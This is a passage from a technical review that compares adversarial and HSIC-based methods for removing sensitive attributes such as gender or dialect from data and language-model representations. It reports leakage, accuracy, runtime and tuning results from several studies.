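The adversarial method was four to eight points more accurate on every dataset, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial training always loses more accuracy. The fairness results were mixed, and they describe only one classifier's decisions. A representation can support fair decisions while still revealing S.

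Two experiments described earlier support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Wang and colleagues' conditional decoder hid handwritten digits well only when combined with an adversary, but it had no separate penalty on dependence. Tang and colleagues predicted treatment effects more accurately with a direct penalty than with gradient reversal, but with 1,000 treatment components the penalty's error was less than 4% lower.

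### Representations from language models

Recent comparisons mostly start from the representations of a pretrained language model and try to erase one attribute. Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator, their method based on HSIC, against five others on Bias in Bios and the two Dial tasks. The one adversarial method among the five, adversarial scrubbing, fine-tunes the language model itself while an adversary tries to predict S. INLP repeatedly projects out linear directions, kSAL erases S with kernel features, and FaRM and KRaM use an objective from data compression.

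The researchers used a demanding post-hoc test. For each representation, they trained three neural networks from different starting weights and seven support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, then reported the highest accuracy among the ten. In one experiment with a simplified version of Obliviator, the neural networks could not predict gender better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. If the researchers had used only neural networks, they would have concluded that the erasure was complete. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

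On representations from a fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, Obliviator reduced prediction of S to chance on all three tasks. With the best of the other methods, prediction of S stayed 12 points above chance on Dial with mentions as Y, 13 on Dial with sentiment and 14 on Bias in Bios. By the formula above, this allows parity gaps of at least 0.24, 0.35 and 0.30, respectively. Adversarial scrubbing was among the methods that fell short, but Akbari and colleagues don't describe any effort to tune it. The comparison with a frozen language model included no adversarially trained method.

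Another experiment shows how much the answer depends on the purpose. Akbari and colleagues raised the share of African-American English from 50% to 80% among happy tweets, lowered it from 50% to 20% among sad tweets, and ran Obliviator without sentiment labels. The table gives the accuracy of predicting sentiment before erasure and after erasure had reduced the accuracy of predicting S to 55%.

| Share of one dialect in each sentiment class | Before erasure | After erasure |
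|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

At 80% skew, the average difference between dialect groups in true positive rates fell from 38 points to 9. Han and colleagues trained three diverse adversaries on tweets with the same skew and reached a similar gap of 8.4 points, but kept 74.5% accuracy for sentiment, almost 17 points higher than in the first experiment. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, since Han and colleagues used sentiment labels, tested on balanced tweets and averaged the gap differently, but the difference in accuracy is still large. The adversaries were therefore much better for someone who only needs one fairer classifier. They did not make Z suitable for release, because it still revealed dialect 84.5% of the time.

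### Reconstruction compared with HSIC

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues reported that their conditional autoencoder with an HSIC penalty loses much less useful information than Obliviator. They compared the two methods on Bias in Bios at similar levels of leakage. Always guessing "male" on this dataset is right 53.7% of the time. The table gives accuracies in per cent, most of which are approximate.

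| Language model | Gender (S) from Z | Profession (Y), Simai and colleagues | Profession (Y), Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 without task labels, 61 with them |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56 to 65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50 to 70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66 to 74 |

Profession accuracy was 80.5% with the original BERT representations. Even though the new method never used profession labels, it therefore lost about 6 points, compared with about 20 to 25 for Obliviator. On LLaMA, the leakage was still substantial, since 63% accuracy allows a parity gap of at least 0.20. The new method's advantage was smaller on Dial. With mentions as Y, it only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels, and with sentiment as Y, it did better where leakage was low.

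The result concerns two non-adversarial methods. Both remove S by penalising HSIC, and they differ mainly in how they keep everything else, one by reconstructing X and the other by increasing HSIC with X. The other methods compared were INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD, which matches the groups' densities. None of them is an adversarially trained network. Simai and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial erasure is often incomplete and unstable, but did not run a new test. They also cite a 2022 method that trains a very similar autoencoder against a discriminator, which acts as the adversary. Replacing the HSIC penalty with that discriminator, and changing nothing else, would have directly compared the two families.

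The size of the advantage is uncertain. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off. They applied this rule to every method, but it hides variation between runs and favours methods whose results vary more. Akbari and colleagues instead plotted the lowest curve from their runs.

Obliviator may also have done worse when Simai and colleagues tested it than when its inventors, Akbari and colleagues, did. Akbari and colleagues describe only a mild loss of profession accuracy when Obliviator uses task labels to erase gender from DeepSeek representations. In the newer comparison, accuracy fell from 84.8% to about 70% at best. Batch size is one possible reason. Akbari and colleagues found that training on all the data at once consistently worked better than training on batches, but Simai and colleagues used batches of 16,384,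 at least when they measured Obliviator's speed. This resembles the conflict over Xie and colleagues' method, except that the disputed baseline here is non-adversarial.

The leakage results are better supported, because Simai and colleagues tested them in several ways. They tried to predict S from Z with a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's S from the people with the most similar representations. On Bias in Bios, none was more than 3.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. On Dial with mentions as Y, the neural network reached only 52.9% accuracy, but the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, which means a classifier using Z could have a parity gap of at least 0.14.

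They also tested for independence with a permutation test, which doesn't require training a classifier. The test computes HSIC between Z and S, recomputes it after each of many random shuffles of S among people, and checks whether the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size, with mentions as Y.

| Sample size | Original BERT, dependence detected | After erasure, dependence detected |
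|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

If Z were independent of S, the test would detect dependence in about one sample in 20 at every size. It detected dependence in 13, so some remains, but it is weak enough that an attacker would need thousands of labelled examples to find it with this test. Published tests of adversarial methods rarely include a comparable measurement, so it is hard to say whether training against a good adversary would leave more or less dependence.

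### Computing time

Direct penalties need no inner training loop, but they are not always fast. Simai and colleagues measured their method at 1.1 seconds per pass through Bias in Bios with BERT, or 549 seconds for a full run of 500 passes. They estimated that a full run of Obliviator without task labels would take 1,506 seconds on the same H200 graphics processor, and concluded that their method was 1.8 to 2.8 times faster in this setting.

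The times that Akbari and colleagues published for the same task support a different conclusion. On an older and slower processor, an RTX A6000, Obliviator took 483 seconds to bring gender prediction down to chance on BERT and 425 seconds on DeepSeek. The newer method needed 1,274 seconds on DeepSeek, about three times as long. On Dial with mentions as Y, Obliviator took 1,542 seconds and the newer method about 370. Gender was much harder to erase from fine-tuned representations, which took Obliviator more than an hour. The implementation and the extent of erasure can matter more than the choice of method.

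Klein and Nabi report that adversarial training took about four hours on CIFAR-100 and Adult and a day on CelebA. These times aren't fairly comparable with the minutes above, because on images their method trains a whole encoder instead of a small network on top of stored representations. Adversarial scrubbing has the same disadvantage because it changes the language model's weights, so anyone who has the representations but not the model can't use it.

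### Tuning

The methods differ more clearly in tuning effort. Simai and colleagues used the same penalty weight, 5, for all three datasets in their main configuration. On Bias in Bios with BERT, weights between 0.1 and 0.5 kept accuracy for profession at 76% to 77%. At a weight of 5, accuracy fell to 54.7% for gender and 72.3% for profession, and larger weights changed little. Training length had a similarly gradual effect. Between 200 and 500 passes through the data, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% for gender and from 76.3% to 72.3% for profession. A user can therefore adjust the trade-off in small steps with little risk of sudden failure.

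Adversarial training offers less of this safety. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, an adversary weight that reduced leakage in one task stopped the model from learning in another. Klein and Nabi's method has four weights, which they chose by grid search.

Some direct methods are complicated, however. Obliviator has up to five weights and a threshold for choosing eigenvectors. Each round needs enough training to carry information over, but not so much that the encoder becomes too complex for smooth functions to control. Its results were only slightly worse with very large weights on preserving information. Gupta and colleagues' method needs separate weights for its two information terms.

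### Sensitive variables with many values

Adversarial methods have done better than non-adversarial ones when the sensitive variable S has many values. Klein and Nabi, for example, kept post-hoc accuracy below 1% on celebrity photographs of 10,177 different people.

Most of the evidence for direct penalties involves two groups, but Gupta and colleagues used nine age groups on Heritage Health, and Sadeghi and colleagues' kernel method handled the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Thousands of values would severely test penalties that compare people within a batch. If all 10,177 identities were equally common, a batch of 128 photographs would average less than one pair showing the same person. The contrastive estimate compares people who share a value of S, so it would have almost nothing to compare. A batch of 16,384 would contain about 13,000 such pairs. That might be enough for an HSIC penalty,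 although Simai and colleagues used only two groups when they tested theirs on language-model representations.

### The need for labels

Every method here needs S for at least part of the training data, but only some need it afterwards. Moyer and colleagues stress that their encoder can process data from new people without knowing S, which matters when S is expensive to collect or when the law discourages sharing it. Obliviator and the encoder from Simai and colleagues don't need S for new people either. The Variational Fair Autoencoder and the adversarial method from Xie and colleagues give S to the encoder, so in their original forms they require it for every new person. Both the adversarial and non-adversarial families include methods whose encoders don't take S as input.

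Adversarial scrubbing requires task labels Y, while Obliviator can work without them, though less accurately. On Dial with sentiment as Y, at a parity gap of about 0.03, Obliviator kept roughly 67% accuracy with sentiment labels and 60% without them. Simai and colleagues' method kept about 69% without using the labels. A method that doesn't need Y is the only practical choice for a data owner who doesn't know what other people will use Z for, and the best published results without Y now come from direct penalties. Adversarial methods can also run without Y, as Edwards and Storkey's could in 2015, but the recent comparisons on language-model representations did not include one that does.
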